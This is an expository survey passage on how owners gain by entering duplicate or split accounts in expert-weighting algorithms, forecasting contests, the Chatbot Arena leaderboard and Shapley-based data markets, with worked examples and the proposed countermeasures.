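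Regret counts every round equally, so a low total gives little assurance to an operator who faces one decision with much higher stakes than the rest. The operator could scale the losses by the stakes, but this slows learning. If one decision matters 100 times as much as a routine one, the loss in a routine round can be at most 0.01. With η = 0.1, a rival would then need at least 4,600 routine rounds to match the combined weight of 100 copies.

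### One starting weight per owner

An operator who knows which accounts share an owner can give each owner an equal starting weight and divide it among that owner's accounts. With ten owners, an owner with 100 copies would get a total weight of 1/10, or 1/1,000 per copy. The copies make the same forecasts and incur the same losses, so their combined weight stays equal to what a single account would have had.

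The guarantee then depends on the number of owners. Mourtada and Maillard's result allows unequal starting weights, and bounds the regret against an account with starting weight π by ln(1/π)/η. For squared error and η = 1/2, the regret against an account with a starting weight of 1/10 is at most 4.6 units, even if another owner opens a million accounts.

This rule disadvantages an honest owner with 100 different models. If one model proves much better than the others, its influence must grow from a starting weight of 1/1,000, and the bound on the operator's regret against it is 13.8 units. However, the operator's regret against the average loss of the owner's 100 models is still at most 4.6 units.

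If the loss is the squared error and η is at most 1/2, the owner cannot gain by making different forecasts from different accounts. The function exp(−η × loss) is then concave in the forecast, so a single account that always reports the weighted average of the owner's forecasts keeps at least as much weight as the separate accounts do together, whatever the outcomes. Dividing a fixed starting weight is therefore safe against both copies and hedging across accounts.

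### Returning under a new name

An owner whose model has forecast badly can abandon its account and open a new one. The owner's gain depends on the weight the operator gives newcomers. In Mourtada and Maillard's *GrowingHedge* algorithm, a newcomer starts as if its past losses had equalled those of the operator's combined forecast. This is a reasonable assumption about an unknown model, but it lets an owner replace a bad record with a better one. If the old account has lost 60 units more than the combined forecast and the learning rate η is 0.1, opening a new account multiplies the owner's weight by about 400.

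Over many rounds, an owner who keeps returning under new names does no more damage than one who runs copies. With equal starting weights, squared error and η = 1/2, the operator's regret against any original account is at most 2 ln M, where M is the number of accounts ever opened. If an owner joins a panel of ten and keeps returning until the total reaches 1,000 accounts, the bound rises only from 4.6 to 13.8.

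The greater danger is that many accounts join at once just before an important question. In *FreshMarkovHedge*, a close relative of GrowingHedge with the same guarantee, newcomers' share of the total weight equals their share of all the starting weights given out so far. If 90 new accounts join a panel of ten, they hold 90% of the weight before making any forecasts.

Mourtada and Maillard also consider having all accounts that enter in the same round share one starting weight. If that weight equals the founding members' combined weight, and nobody else has joined, the 90 newcomers get 50% between them. An owner can get around this limit by spreading its entries over many rounds, so the operator can reduce the shared weight over time, for example to 1/t in round t. Accounts that enter in round 1,000 then start with about 0.1% of the total between them, however many there are. The starting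 weights for all 10,000 rounds add up to only about 9.8 times the founders' weight.

This rule does not require the operator to know who owns the new accounts, but it treats honest newcomers as harshly as an attacker's copies. If a good model enters alone in round 1,000, the bound on the operator's regret from then until round 10,000 is 18.5 units. If an attacker opens 99 accounts in the same round, the bound rises to 27.7. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, describe a similar burden on newcomers in communities where anyone can take a new name. Cooperation can survive there through a convention that newcomers "pay their dues" by accepting poor treatment from established members.

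The rule also does nothing about copies among the founding accounts, which all enter in the first round. An owner with 90 of the 100 founding accounts gets 90% of the weight those accounts share.

### A rule that rewards honest forecasts

Accounts that compete for influence may not report what they believe. Freeman and colleagues showed this in 2020 for an algorithm similar to Hedge that multiplies each weight by 1 − η × loss. Suppose one expert thinks an event has a 50% chance of happening and two others forecast 0. If the event happens, the other two lose so much weight that each unit the first expert keeps is a larger share of the total, so the first expert has more to gain from an accurate forecast in that case. With η = 0.5 and equal starting weights, its best report is about 0.53, although the gain over reporting 0.5 is tiny.

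The paper's alternative, *Weighted-Score Update*, is based on the weighted-score betting pool. Each account's current weight serves as its wealth, and in every round it stakes a fraction η of it. The new weight is

old weight × (1 − η × (own loss − average loss)),

where the average is weighted by the accounts' current weights. As in the pool, an honest report gives the best expected result. *On the price of exact truthfulness in incentive-compatible online learning* (2024) shows that, within a broad class of learning rules, every truthful one amounts to a betting pool of this general kind, which pays out exactly what the accounts put in and never takes an account below zero.

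Splitting an account doesn't change its owner's total weight after an update, just as it doesn't change the pool's payouts. Suppose an account has a weight of 0.4 and a loss of 0.1, and the rest of the panel has a loss of 0.3. The average loss is 0.22, so with η = 0.5 the account's weight rises to 0.424. If the owner instead has accounts of 0.1 and 0.3 with the same forecast, their weights rise to 0.106 and 0.318, which also total 0.424. The totals stay equal in every later round.

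But the algorithm starts each of the K accounts with a weight of 1/K, so an owner still gains weight by opening more accounts. The operator has to fix the starting weight per owner here as well. Over T rounds, the regret is at most 2√(T ln K). For 10,000 rounds, that is about 303 with 10 accounts and 526 with 1,000. These bounds are almost three times as high as Hedge's, but they also grow slowly with the number of accounts. On the football data, the algorithm performed almost exactly like the similar rule that does not guarantee an incentive to report truthfully, and Hedge did better than both.

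The proof of honesty covers only experts who care about their weight in the next round. Those who look further ahead can sometimes gain by misreporting, though the gains were negligible in the examples that Freeman and colleagues found. For such experts they propose another rule, *ELF-X*, which draws a winner for each event and then follows the account with the most wins. Giving each owner a single chance per event, split among its accounts, would not make ELF-X neutral, because the owner's wins would also be split and each account might have too few to come first. The operator would also have to add up each owner's wins.

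Copies do far more harm if the operator can consult only one account per round, for instance because it must pay for each answer. It then learns nothing about the other accounts in that round. According to Freeman and colleagues, a standard algorithm for this setting has regret of order √(TK ln K), which grows about 17-fold when the number of accounts rises from 10 to 1,000. The comparable bound for Hedge grows only 1.7-fold.

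Their own truthful algorithm for this setting also reserves a fraction of its rounds for accounts chosen at random, so copies keep some influence however badly they forecast. With 10 accounts and 10,000 rounds, the recommended settings guarantee each account about 0.8% of the rounds. An owner with 90 of 100 accounts is guaranteed about 20%. The regret bound also exceeds 10,000 with 100 accounts, so it provides no guarantee. The operator can fix this by choosing an owner at random instead of an account.

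### Weights based on similarity

An operator who does not know the owners can compare the accounts' outputs and make similar accounts share their weight. Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces*, set out requirements for such a scheme. They treat each item as a point and assume that the operator has a suitable measure of distance. For forecasting models, this could be the root-mean-square difference between their past forecasts. The weights of all items add up to 1 and should meet five conditions, which the paper calls axioms:

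- *Positivity*: every item gets some weight.
- *Symmetry*: items get equal weight if they can trade places without changing the pattern of distances.
- *Clone fairness*: items that are very close together get nearly equal weights.
- *Continuity*: moving the items slightly changes each weight only slightly.
- *Locality*: adding a near-copy of an item hardly affects items beyond a certain distance from it.

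Berriaud and Wattenhofer construct the weights through an imaginary vote. The operator chooses a radius r, and every point within r of at least one item gets one vote, which it splits equally among all the items within r. An item's weight is its share of all the votes. They prove that this method meets all five conditions for Euclidean (straight-line) distance, with locality holding beyond 2r.

Suppose items A and B lie 5 units apart on a line, and r is 1. Each gets the votes from a stretch of length 2, so each has a weight of 50%. Someone then adds a copy, A′, 0.1 units from A on the side away from B. A and A′ together cover a stretch of length 2.1 and share almost all of it, so each gets 1.05 of the 4.1 votes. The table also shows the results for copies further from A.

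| Distance between A and A′ | Weight of A | Weight of A′ | Weight of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 25.6% | 25.6% | 48.8% |
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| 2 or more | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |

Adding more copies between A and A′ would not reduce B's weight further, because they would not cover any new region. However, an owner can evade the rule by altering each copy until it is at least 2r from the others. The operator can make this harder by choosing a larger r, but then more honest models with similar forecasts must share their weight, even though similarity does not prove that they have a common owner.

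A long record can make a copy easier to disguise. If the operator compares models on 1,000 past questions, each model is a point in 1,000-dimensional space, where balls overlap little even when their centres are close together. If a copy is only 0.1 × r from the original, the two balls share about 11% of their volume. A and A′ would then get about 33% each and B about 35%, so the copy would be almost as profitable as an unrelated model. The proofs still hold, but a copy has to be much closer to the original before the two share most of their weight. An operator could reduce this problem by describing each model with a few summary measures.

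### Conditions that conflict

Berriaud and Wattenhofer prove that *class continuity* conflicts with symmetry and clone fairness. Class continuity is the seemingly natural requirement that a group of near-copies have about the same combined weight as the single item they resemble. Their example has one distant item and a tight cluster of three, in which two items almost coincide and the third is a little further away. Under class continuity, the close pair counts as one item, so as the cluster shrinks, the third item's weight approaches 1/4 and the weight of each item in the pair approaches 1/8. But all three items are now practically identical, so clone fairness requires their weights to be nearly equal.

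If the three items instead form an equilateral triangle, all equally far from the distant one, symmetry gives each of the three a weight of 1/6. Both arrangements shrink towards the same point but give different weights. Berriaud and Wattenhofer therefore replace class continuity with locality, which protects distant items but leaves more freedom in how weight moves within a cluster.

Clone fairness disadvantages anyone whose model is copied. If a rival adds nine near-copies of a model that held half of the total weight, the original keeps only about 5%. The combined forecast hardly changes as long as the copies agree with the original, but the rival controls most of the cluster's weight and could later change the copies' forecasts. Dropping clone fairness could be worse, because a carefully placed near-copy might take all of the original's weight. To return the weight to the original, the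 operator would need to know which model came first and who made the others. Berriaud and Wattenhofer suggest using their method to limit the influence of Sybils after the operator has detected them, so the operator still needs a way to detect them.

The voting method can violate symmetry if the operator measures the average absolute difference between forecasts instead of the root-mean-square difference, because two items equally far from a third may still share different amounts of space with it. The weights can also be hard to compute exactly, since the number of regions to consider may double with each additional item. The paper proposes approximating them by random sampling. For 100 items, its simplest guarantee requires about 415 million sample points per item to put every weight within one percentage point of its true value with 95% confidence, but the paper also describes faster methods.

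### Duplicate tasks in benchmarks

The paper's main application is to benchmarks, which combine a model's scores on several tasks into one number. Near-duplicate tasks distort the result in the same way as duplicate accounts. Suppose one model scores 90 on task A and 60 on task B, while another scores 70 and 85. The second model has the higher average, 77.5 to 75. If the designer adds a near-copy of task A and counts all three tasks equally, the first model leads by 80 to 75. With the weights from the first row of the table, the second model stays ahead by 77.3 to 75.4.

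Berriaud and Wattenhofer argue that designers could then keep adding tasks without worrying that some resemble existing ones. They cite CoLA and SST-2, two tasks from the GLUE collection of language-understanding tests, as a real example of similar tasks. The designer must still choose how to measure the distance between tasks, and that choice determines which of them count as near-copies.

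## Contests and leaderboards with many entries from one developer

Contests and leaderboards reward whoever comes first, even if the lead is tiny. Suppose n developers enter one model each, the models are equally good, and independent luck decides the order. Each developer then wins with probability 1/n. If one developer enters k models instead, it holds k of the n + k − 1 entries and wins with probability k/(n + k − 1). In a contest with 20 developers, a developer that enters five models raises its chance of winning from 5% to 21%.

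Each new entry also competes with the owner's earlier ones, so it adds less to the owner's chance of winning than the one before. Going from k to k + 1 entries raises that chance by (n − 1)/((n + k)(n + k − 1)). Suppose the prize is $10,000, an entry costs $100, and 19 of the 20 developers enter one model each. The remaining developer profits from every extra entry up to the 25th, and with 25 entries has a 57% chance of winning. But if all 20 developers enter 25 models each, every developer's chance is 5% again, and each has spent $2,500 instead of $100.

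### Copies and variants

The formula assumes that chance affects each entry's score independently. This is false for exact copies if the organiser runs all models on the same fixed test and each model always gives the same answers, because the copies then get identical scores. If there is only one prize, the copies help only when the owner ties with someone else for first place and the organiser breaks the tie by lot. If there are several prizes, the owner of the best model can take the top five places by entering five copies.

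Scores can also be partly correlated, for instance because all of an owner's models share the same training. Suppose the scores are normally distributed and every pair has a correlation of ρ (rho). The best entry's expected lead over the owner's average is then √(1 − ρ) times what it would be with independent scores. With a correlation of 0.75, the lead is half as large. An owner therefore gains most from entries whose scores vary independently.

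In a forecasting contest, an owner can create such differences at will. Suppose the highest total Brier score wins, and the rivals all forecast 0.5 for five evenly matched games. An owner with 32 accounts can enter every possible combination of zeros and ones. On average, these entries score 1.25 points less than an honest one, but one of them is certain to get all five games right and score 1.25 points more.

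Even a forecaster with a single account has a reason to exaggerate. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) describes a forecaster who believes that an event has a probability of 0.8 and faces a rival who reports 0.9. An honest report wins only if the event does not happen, which the forecaster considers 20% likely. Reporting anything above 0.9 raises the forecaster's estimated chance of winning to 80%, because that report wins if the event happens.

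The same paper gives a real case from Kaggle, a website for machine-learning contests. Kaggle's annual contest on American college basketball allows each participant two entries. Andrew Landgraf, who won in 2017, said he had modelled his competitors' likely submissions as well as the games. He then searched for the submission with the best chance of finishing in the top five.

### How Chatbot Arena rates models

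Some leaderboards let a developer test many models and publish only the best score. Testing more models raises the expected best score even if the models are no better. If the scores vary by chance according to a normal distribution, the best of two is on average 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, the best of ten is 1.54 above, and the best of 50 is 2.25 above.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, investigated this practice on Chatbot Arena, a public website that ranks language models. A user types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models, and votes for one of them or declares a tie. The site turns the votes into ratings with the *Bradley-Terry model*, which assigns each model i a strength βᵢ. The probability that model i beats model j is

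1/(1 + exp(βⱼ − βᵢ)).

The operator estimates the strengths that best explain all the votes and converts them to a scale on which a lead of 400 points means ten-to-one odds of winning and a lead of 50 points means a 57% chance. If the site ranked models by their plain win rates, an owner could enter weak models for its main model to beat. Under the Bradley-Terry model, such wins raise a rating little because the estimate accounts for the opponents' strength.

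### Private variants and identical copies

Developers can also test unreleased models on the site under code names. To count these private variants, Singh and colleagues collected 5,864 battles between January and March 2025 and asked the models which company had trained them. They attributed 27 private variants to Meta, 10 to Google and 7 to Amazon. Meta tested its variants shortly before releasing Llama 4, and it had 16 more on a separate leaderboard for models that process images.

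These counts are estimates because models can misstate their origin. Some of the private entries identified themselves as ChatGPT, trained by OpenAI, but Singh and colleagues attributed them to the site's operator, which was running a research project that routed prompts to other companies' models. Another 14 private models remained unidentified. The counts also probably miss variants that appeared only outside the three-month study.

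The paper discloses that several of its authors work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. They used Cohere's models to test the effect of multiple entries. In March 2025, they submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B without telling the operator that the copies were the same. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four other models ranked between them.

They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, both of which had been candidates for release. These scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. Noise alone would rarely produce a 38-point gap, but the paper describes these as the lowest and highest scores the two versions obtained, so chance may explain part of it.

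Singh and colleagues did not know the scores of other companies' private variants, so they simulated the effect of selecting the best. Testing 20 different variants raised the best simulated score by about 50 points, which implies a standard deviation of about 27 points among the variants' measured scores. The paper's summary of findings still gives an older, much larger estimate of about 100 points for ten variants.

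### What the operator disputes

The site's operator, Arena (formerly LMArena), replied that the identical copies' scores had overlapping confidence intervals and differed no more than expected from chance. This is correct, but it does not remove the advantage. If the published margins are 95% intervals, chance alone makes the scores of two identical copies differ by about 12 points on average, so a developer who keeps the better score gains about 6 points.

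Arena estimated the boost from 50 private tests with 3,000 votes each at about 11 points. In a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, it objected that the original simulation drew scores from a normal distribution with an arbitrary variance and mixed real differences between variants with random measurement errors. Arena considers helping a developer find its best variant part of a benchmark's job.

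For identical variants, Singh and colleagues and Arena give similar figures for the boost. Singh and colleagues calculate that 3,000 votes leave a standard error of 6.34 points, and they estimate the boost from 50 variants at 17.7 points. Their approximation overstates the expected maximum. The exact value for a normal distribution is 14.3 points, not far from Arena's figure of 11.

Most of the disagreement is about variants whose true ratings differ. The table uses the same standard error and assumes a standard deviation of 20 points in those ratings, an illustrative value from Singh and colleagues. It shows separately, in points, the real improvement and the amount by which the published score overstates the chosen variant's true rating.

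| Variants tested | Identical variants: overstatement | Different variants: real improvement | Different variants: overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.6 | 10.8 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 9.8 | 29.3 | 3.0 |
| 27 | 12.7 | 38.1 | 3.8 |
| 50 | 14.3 | 42.9 | 4.3 |

If variants differ this much, most of the boost comes from selecting a model that the site's voters really prefer, so Arena's objection is sound as far as measurement error goes. But a competitor that develops equally good variants and can test only one on the site still finishes about 38 points behind a developer that tests 27. This advantage depends on how much real variants differ, and neither side has published the scores needed to calculate it.

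Arena also argues that the overstatement disappears as new votes arrive. If the operator keeps the old votes in the calculation, 3,000 new votes halve the 12.7-point overstatement for 27 identical variants, and 27,000 reduce it to 1.3 points. New votes do not remove the real improvement from choosing among different variants.

That improvement may not help users outside the site. Private variants also give developers more of the site's prompts. By running three variants instead of one, Cohere increased the share of prompts it collected from 5.9% to 19.4%. Singh and colleagues trained otherwise identical models on different mixtures of data. The model trained without data from the site won 23.5% of comparisons against a Llama model on ArenaHard, a test based on the site's prompts. The model that got 70% of its training data from the site won 49.9%. Scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test,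 did not improve. Arena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and uses a language model as the judge, so its results do not show what would happen on the live leaderboard.

The two sides also disagree about access. Singh and colleagues found no private variants from academic laboratories and concluded that only some developers knew about the option. Arena said its policy had been public since March 2024, that any developer could submit variants as capacity allowed, and that large companies test more models because they develop more.

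### Changes to the leaderboard's rules

Singh and colleagues recommended that the operator publish every score permanently, including those of private variants, and limit each developer to a fixed number of variants, such as three at a time. In its reply, Arena instead promised a "provisional" label for models from developers that had tested more than ten variants in parallel. It would remove the label after 2,000 new votes.

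Arena's policy of 30 April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, applies a similar label, "preliminary", to any released model that developers first tested anonymously. The label stays until the model has "enough fresh votes", but the policy gives no number. Developers may test as many variants as the system's constraints allow. Arena shares the results with them privately, and they may withdraw a variant during testing. By contrast, once Arena starts testing a public model, it will not stop, and it publishes the score.

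A developer can therefore still choose its best variant in private. Under the policy, Arena shares a result only after at least 1,000 votes. At 1,000 votes, the standard error is about 11 points, so the best of 27 identical variants would score about 22 points too high until new votes corrected the score.

The policy does address another of the study's complaints, that the model on the leaderboard might not be the one the public can use. A developer that wants a score listed before the official release must confirm in writing that the listed and released models are identical. If they turn out to differ, Arena removes the model. An undated version of the policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, keeps these rules and still doesn't limit the number of private variants.

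### A lottery that rewards honest forecasts

A contest organiser can remove the incentive to exaggerate by choosing the winner partly by chance. Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest without randomness can always make an honest forecast strictly better than every other report. A report either wins or loses under each outcome, so only finitely many patterns of wins and losses are possible. But a forecaster can report infinitely many different probabilities, so many of them must lead to the same pattern.

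Their *Event Lotteries Forecasting Competition Mechanism*, or ELF, turns the competitive scoring rule from the betting pools into a lottery for one prize. With n accounts, account i wins with probability

(1/n) × (1 + sᵢ − average score of the other accounts),

where sᵢ is again the account's score from 0 to 1. These probabilities always add up to 1. If there are several events, the organiser averages each account's probabilities over all of them.

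As under the competitive scoring rule, a forecaster cannot change its rivals' scores, so an honest report gives it the best chance of winning. This holds even if the forecaster thinks its rivals know more. Its attitude to risk doesn't matter either, because there is only one prize to win or lose. Dividing each score by the total of all scores would again give forecasters a reason to misreport, because the total may be larger under one outcome than under the other.

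ELF does not protect against extra accounts. Suppose there are n forecasters, and one owner's score exceeds its rivals' average by d. If the owner enters the same forecast from k accounts, one of them wins with probability

k/(n + k − 1) × (1 + d(n − 1)/(n + k − 2)).

When d is 0, this is the formula for a contest decided by luck. In the competitive scoring rule example, where d is not 0, the four forecasters were Ann at 0.9, Bob at 0.6, and Cara and Dan at 0.5. With one account, Ann wins the prize with probability 30% if the event happens and 12% if it does not. With three accounts, her chances are 56% and 34%. Extra accounts increased both her gains and her losses under the original scoring rule, but in the lottery they help her whatever the outcome, because every account starts with a chance of winning.

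Extra accounts can help even a forecaster that is always wrong. If it scores 0 while nine rivals score 1, it cannot win with one account, but with ten it wins 26% of the time. A very good forecaster also has a reason to open more accounts, since a single account has at most a 2/n chance of winning, where n is the total number of accounts.

An owner with several accounts still does best by reporting honestly. The owner's total chance of winning rises with each account's score, so entering different forecasts to cover every outcome brings no benefit. An organiser who knows which accounts share an owner could make splitting pointless by giving each owner a fixed weight and setting the probability of winning with the payout formula of the weighted-score betting pool.

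A second version, I-ELF, runs a separate lottery for each event and picks the forecaster with the most wins, as ELF-X does. If the events are independent, the probability that the most accurate forecaster wins approaches 1 as the number of events grows, so copies of a worse model become very unlikely to win.

However, the best forecaster can need a very large number of events to stand out. Suppose one account scores 0.05 better on average than nine equally good rival accounts. Over 500 events, it expects about 2.8 more wins than any one rival account, with a standard deviation of about 10. If one rival opens 18 more accounts, the expected lead drops to 0.9 wins and the standard deviation to about 6. The best forecaster then needs about three times as many events to stand out as clearly from any one rival account.

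### Entry limits in tournaments for AI forecasters

Organisers can also limit entries directly. The forecasting platform Metaculus runs tournaments in which AI bots forecast real events without human help. Its *Spring 2026 AI Forecasting Benchmark Series* (2026) offered $58,000 in prizes and allowed "one prize-eligible bot per user". This wording limits each user to one bot that can win money, but does not by itself forbid running others.

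For an earlier bot tournament, Metaculus allowed only one bot per person, and people who worked together had to submit a single bot. Any prize money for a group would go to an entity representing it or be split evenly among its members. The rule for groups covers colleagues who each register a version of the same bot, whom a limit per user can miss.

Metaculus's general competition rules are stricter about hidden duplicates. Metaculus disqualifies anyone who enters more than once, voids all of that person's entries, and forbids using several e-mail addresses, identities or devices to get around the limit. An owner who adds a second account therefore risks losing any prize the first one wins. If one entry has a 5% chance of winning and a second would raise this to 9.5%, the second is worthwhile only if the chance of being detected and disqualified is below about 47%.

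Metaculus collects information that may help it find bots with the same owner. In the spring tournament, bot makers had to be willing to share their code or a description of how their bot worked, and each bot had to explain its reasoning with every forecast. To remain eligible for spring prizes, participants in the preceding autumn tournament also had to complete a survey, which partly covered the models they used. Metaculus said it wanted to learn which models and strategies work best. Matching answers could suggest that bots have the same owner but would not prove it.

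The length of a tournament affects how much an owner can gain by evading the limit. For summer 2026, Metaculus (2026) announced a main tournament with $50,000 in prizes and 300 to 500 questions, and a series of two-week tournaments, each with $1,000 in prizes and about 60 questions. If the questions are independent, chance affects an average score over 60 questions about 2.6 times as much as an average over 400 questions. Extra entries are therefore more likely to produce a lucky high score in the short tournaments, although the prizes are much smaller.

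## Data and model markets that pay each participant its marginal contribution

A shop that counts its visitors may hold data that would improve somebody else's forecasts, even if it makes no forecasts of its own. Agarwal, Dahleh and Sarkar (2018), in *A Marketplace for Data*, designed a market that pays such suppliers for the accuracy they add. In their example, retail stores sell minute-by-minute counts of foot traffic, and a logistics company wants to forecast demand for its stock. The market works as follows:

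1. The company submits its past demand figures and bids for accuracy, for instance $1,000 per percentage point of improvement.
2. The operator compares the bid with its current price. If the bid is too low, the operator adds noise to the stores' data or withholds some of them, so the company gets a worse forecast.
3. The operator trains a model on the data and charges the company according to how much its forecasts improve. The company receives the forecasts but never the data.
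4. The operator divides the revenue among the stores and updates the price for the next buyer.

The same design could pay the owners of AI models. Each owner would supply its model's predictions as one more column of data, and the operator's model would learn to combine them.

The company cannot bid for particular datasets, because nobody knows which ones help until a model has used them. The operator therefore has to measure each store's contribution in step 4, and Agarwal and colleagues start from the Shapley value. An exact calculation needs the accuracy of a model trained on every subset of the accounts. Twenty accounts have about a million subsets, and 30 have about a billion. Agarwal and colleagues instead average each account's marginal contribution over a random sample of joining orders, so the work grows only with the square of the number of accounts. Extra accounts still use up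 the operator's computing time, even if they earn their owner nothing.

### Copies of the same data

Suppose A and B hold the same dataset, which is worth 1 to the buyer, and no one else has useful data. Agarwal and colleagues assume that adding a copy does not change the model's accuracy, so only the first account to join adds value. With one account each, A and B each have a Shapley value of 1/2. If A enters the data from k accounts, each of the k + 1 accounts is equally likely to join first, so A collects k/(k + 1), which is 2/3 with two accounts and 10/11 with ten.

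Any other formula that has *budget balance* and *equal treatment* would give the same result. Budget balance means the operator pays out exactly the total value, and equal treatment means accounts with identical data receive identical payments. Here k + 1 identical accounts must share a total of 1, so each gets 1/(k + 1) and A gets k/(k + 1) for its k accounts.

Agarwal and colleagues prove the conflict by comparing two markets in which every account sells the same data. In the first, A has two accounts and B has one. In the second, A, B and C are separate sellers with one account each. An operator who does not know who owns the accounts sees three identical accounts in both markets and has to pay each of them 1/3. This is fair to C in the second market, but it gives A 2/3 in the first, where A would have earned 1/2 with one account.

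Burnat and Davidson make a similar argument that does not depend on budget balance. Two accounts with the same data may belong to one owner or to two owners who collected the data independently. An operator that sees only data and account names has to treat both cases alike. If it pays the pair as one contributor, it underpays at least one owner when there are two honest ones, and if it pays both accounts in full, it rewards a single owner who copied the data to a second account.

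An operator could abandon equal treatment and pay only the first account to submit the data. Copies would then earn nothing, but an honest owner who collected the same data a day later would also earn nothing, and a thief would have a reason to register a stolen file quickly.

### Splitting data that are useful only together

An owner can also gain without copying anything. Burnat and Davidson use the introductory example, with two datasets that are worth nothing separately and 1 together, to prove an impossibility theorem. It covers all games with finitely many participants in which the value never falls when somebody joins. No payment rule can have both of these properties for every such game:

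- Each account receives exactly its Shapley value in the game that the operator sees.
- No owner can raise its total payment by replacing one account with several.

To prove this, suppose a rule has the first property. A and B each receive 1/2 when they have one account each. A then splits its data between two accounts so that value arises only if both accounts and B take part. The three accounts are interchangeable, so each has a Shapley value of 1/3. A therefore collects 2/3, which violates the second property. The total value in this example is always 0 or 1, so the theorem holds even for games restricted to those two values.

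The proof uses only two properties of the Shapley value: it balances the budget and treats interchangeable accounts equally. Any other rule with both properties also pays A 1/2 before the split and 2/3 after it. To prevent this gain, an operator has to give up one of the properties or find out which accounts belong to the same participant.

Teams of AI agents could create the same incentive. Suppose a report needs one owner's research agent and another owner's writing agent. If the first owner registers its research agent as two agents, one for searching and one for note-taking, and neither is useful without the other, that owner's share of the credit rises from 1/2 to 2/3 for the same work.

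The general formula follows from the same argument. If n participants are all indispensable, each has a Shapley value of 1/n. When one of them splits into k accounts, there are n + k − 1 indispensable accounts, and the owner collects k/(n + k − 1). Its manipulation gain is

nk/(n + k − 1).

If one of ten participants splits into ten accounts, its owner's share grows to about 5.3 times its original size. An owner with k accounts gets the same share as a developer with k entries in a contest decided by luck.

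Real data are rarely so complementary. When Burnat and Davidson trained a classifier on data from eight providers, splitting one provider three ways raised its Shapley payment by 60%. The formula gives an increase of 140% for the same split when all eight participants are indispensable.

### Leave-one-out payments

Leave-one-out values take much less computation, because the operator trains only one extra model per account. But two sellers of the same data both receive 0, which is why Agarwal and colleagues reject the method.

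Paying each participant its marginal contribution deters owners from copying their own data. Suppose A and B hold unrelated datasets worth 1/2 each, so each receives 1/2. If A enters its dataset from two accounts, removing either account leaves the market with the same data, so A's total payment drops to 0.

However, A can use the same effect against B. If A obtains B's dataset and enters it from a second account, B's payment drops to 0, while A still receives 1/2 for its own data. A gains nothing directly, but it may want to drive B out of the market. If the operator rescales the payments to add up to the full revenue, A also receives the half that B lost.

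Leave-one-out payments also reward a participant for splitting its data among complementary accounts. In the game where A's and B's data are useful only together, A receives 1 if it uses one account. If A splits its data among k accounts that are all indispensable, each account receives 1, so A collects k.

The false-name bids in the auction example worked the same way, because a truthful bidder's profit in a Vickrey-Clarke-Groves auction equals its leave-one-out value. The bidder made a profit of 2 under one name and a total of 4 under two names, 2 from each.

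### Banzhaf payments

The Banzhaf value treats an owner's copies less generously than the Shapley value. Suppose again that A and B hold the same data and A has k accounts. An account adds value only if none of the other k accounts is present, which is true of one of the 2^k possible subsets. Each account's Banzhaf value is therefore 2^(−k), and A's total is

k × 2^(−k).

The total is 1/2 with one or two accounts, 3/8 with three, and about 0.01 with ten. These totals match those for complementary data, where an account adds value only if all k others are present.

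A therefore gains nothing from a second account and loses from a third. But the operator also pays out less of the value as the number of accounts grows. With three accounts for A and one for B, the payments total 1/2. If the operator rescales them to distribute the full value of 1, each of the k + 1 accounts must receive 1/(k + 1), because the rule treats equal accounts equally, and A's share is again k/(k + 1).

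Without rescaling, A can still harm B by opening a second account with the same data. A's total payment stays at 1/2, while B's falls from 1/2 to 1/4.

In any game, an owner's total Banzhaf value stays the same when it splits one account into two. *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games* (Han, Wooldridge and colleagues, 2020) lists this property, called *2-efficiency*, among those that define the Banzhaf value. The total can change when the owner splits one account into three or more. Suppose A is the only useful seller, and its dataset has three parts, any two of which are enough to train a model worth 1. With one account, A receives 1. If A opens a separate account for each part, an account adds value when exactly one of the other two is present, which is true of half the subsets of the other accounts. Each account therefore receives 1/2, and A collects 1.5.

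The gain can be larger if the dataset has more parts. If A has nine parts and any five are enough, nine accounts collect about 2.46 in total for a model worth 1, so the operator would have to pay out more than the buyer's model is worth. The Banzhaf value is therefore not false-name-proof in general, even without rescaling.

### Which semivalues deter copying

Han and colleagues studied copying in *submodular* games, in which a participant's marginal contribution never rises as the group it joins grows. Training data often behave roughly like this, since the first thousand examples usually improve a model more than the next thousand. Han and colleagues also assume that a copy adds nothing to a group that already contains the original or another copy.

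In one example, participant A adds 3 units of value if it joins before its two rivals, 2 if it joins after one of them, and 1 if it joins last. With one account, A is equally likely to be first, second or third, so its Shapley value is the average, 2. With two accounts, only the one that joins earlier adds value, and it is more likely to precede the rivals than a single account would be. The chance that neither rival is ahead of it rises from 1/3 to 1/2, and the chance that both are ahead drops from 1/3 to 1/6. A's total Shapley value becomes 3 × 1/2 + 2 × 1/3 + 1 × 1/6, or about 2.33.

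The table extends this example by assuming that the rivals' data behave the same way as A's, so the total value is 6. It shows A's total payment under several rules, including a "Robust Shapley value" that Han and colleagues designed.

| A's accounts | Shapley | Banzhaf | Banzhaf, rescaled | Leave-one-out | Robust Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| 2 | 2.33 | 2.00 | 2.18 | 0 | 1.33 |
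| 3 | 2.50 | 1.50 | 1.89 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Limit for very many | 3.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Han and colleagues prove that in every submodular game, copying never lowers the owner's total Shapley payment. Each extra copy adds less to the payment than the one before. As the number of copies grows, the total approaches the value the owner's data would have alone, because one of the copies almost always joins first. An owner whose data overlap with nobody else's gains nothing from copying, because those data are worth the same in any group. Owners whose data are mostly redundant gain the most.

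They also give a general condition for a semivalue to deter copying. A semivalue pays an owner a weighted sum of contributions to groups of other participants, where group size excludes the owner's own copies. For every size p, copying must never increase the total weight on groups of at most p participants. Contributions to small groups are the most valuable in a submodular game, so an owner gains if copying moves weight towards them.

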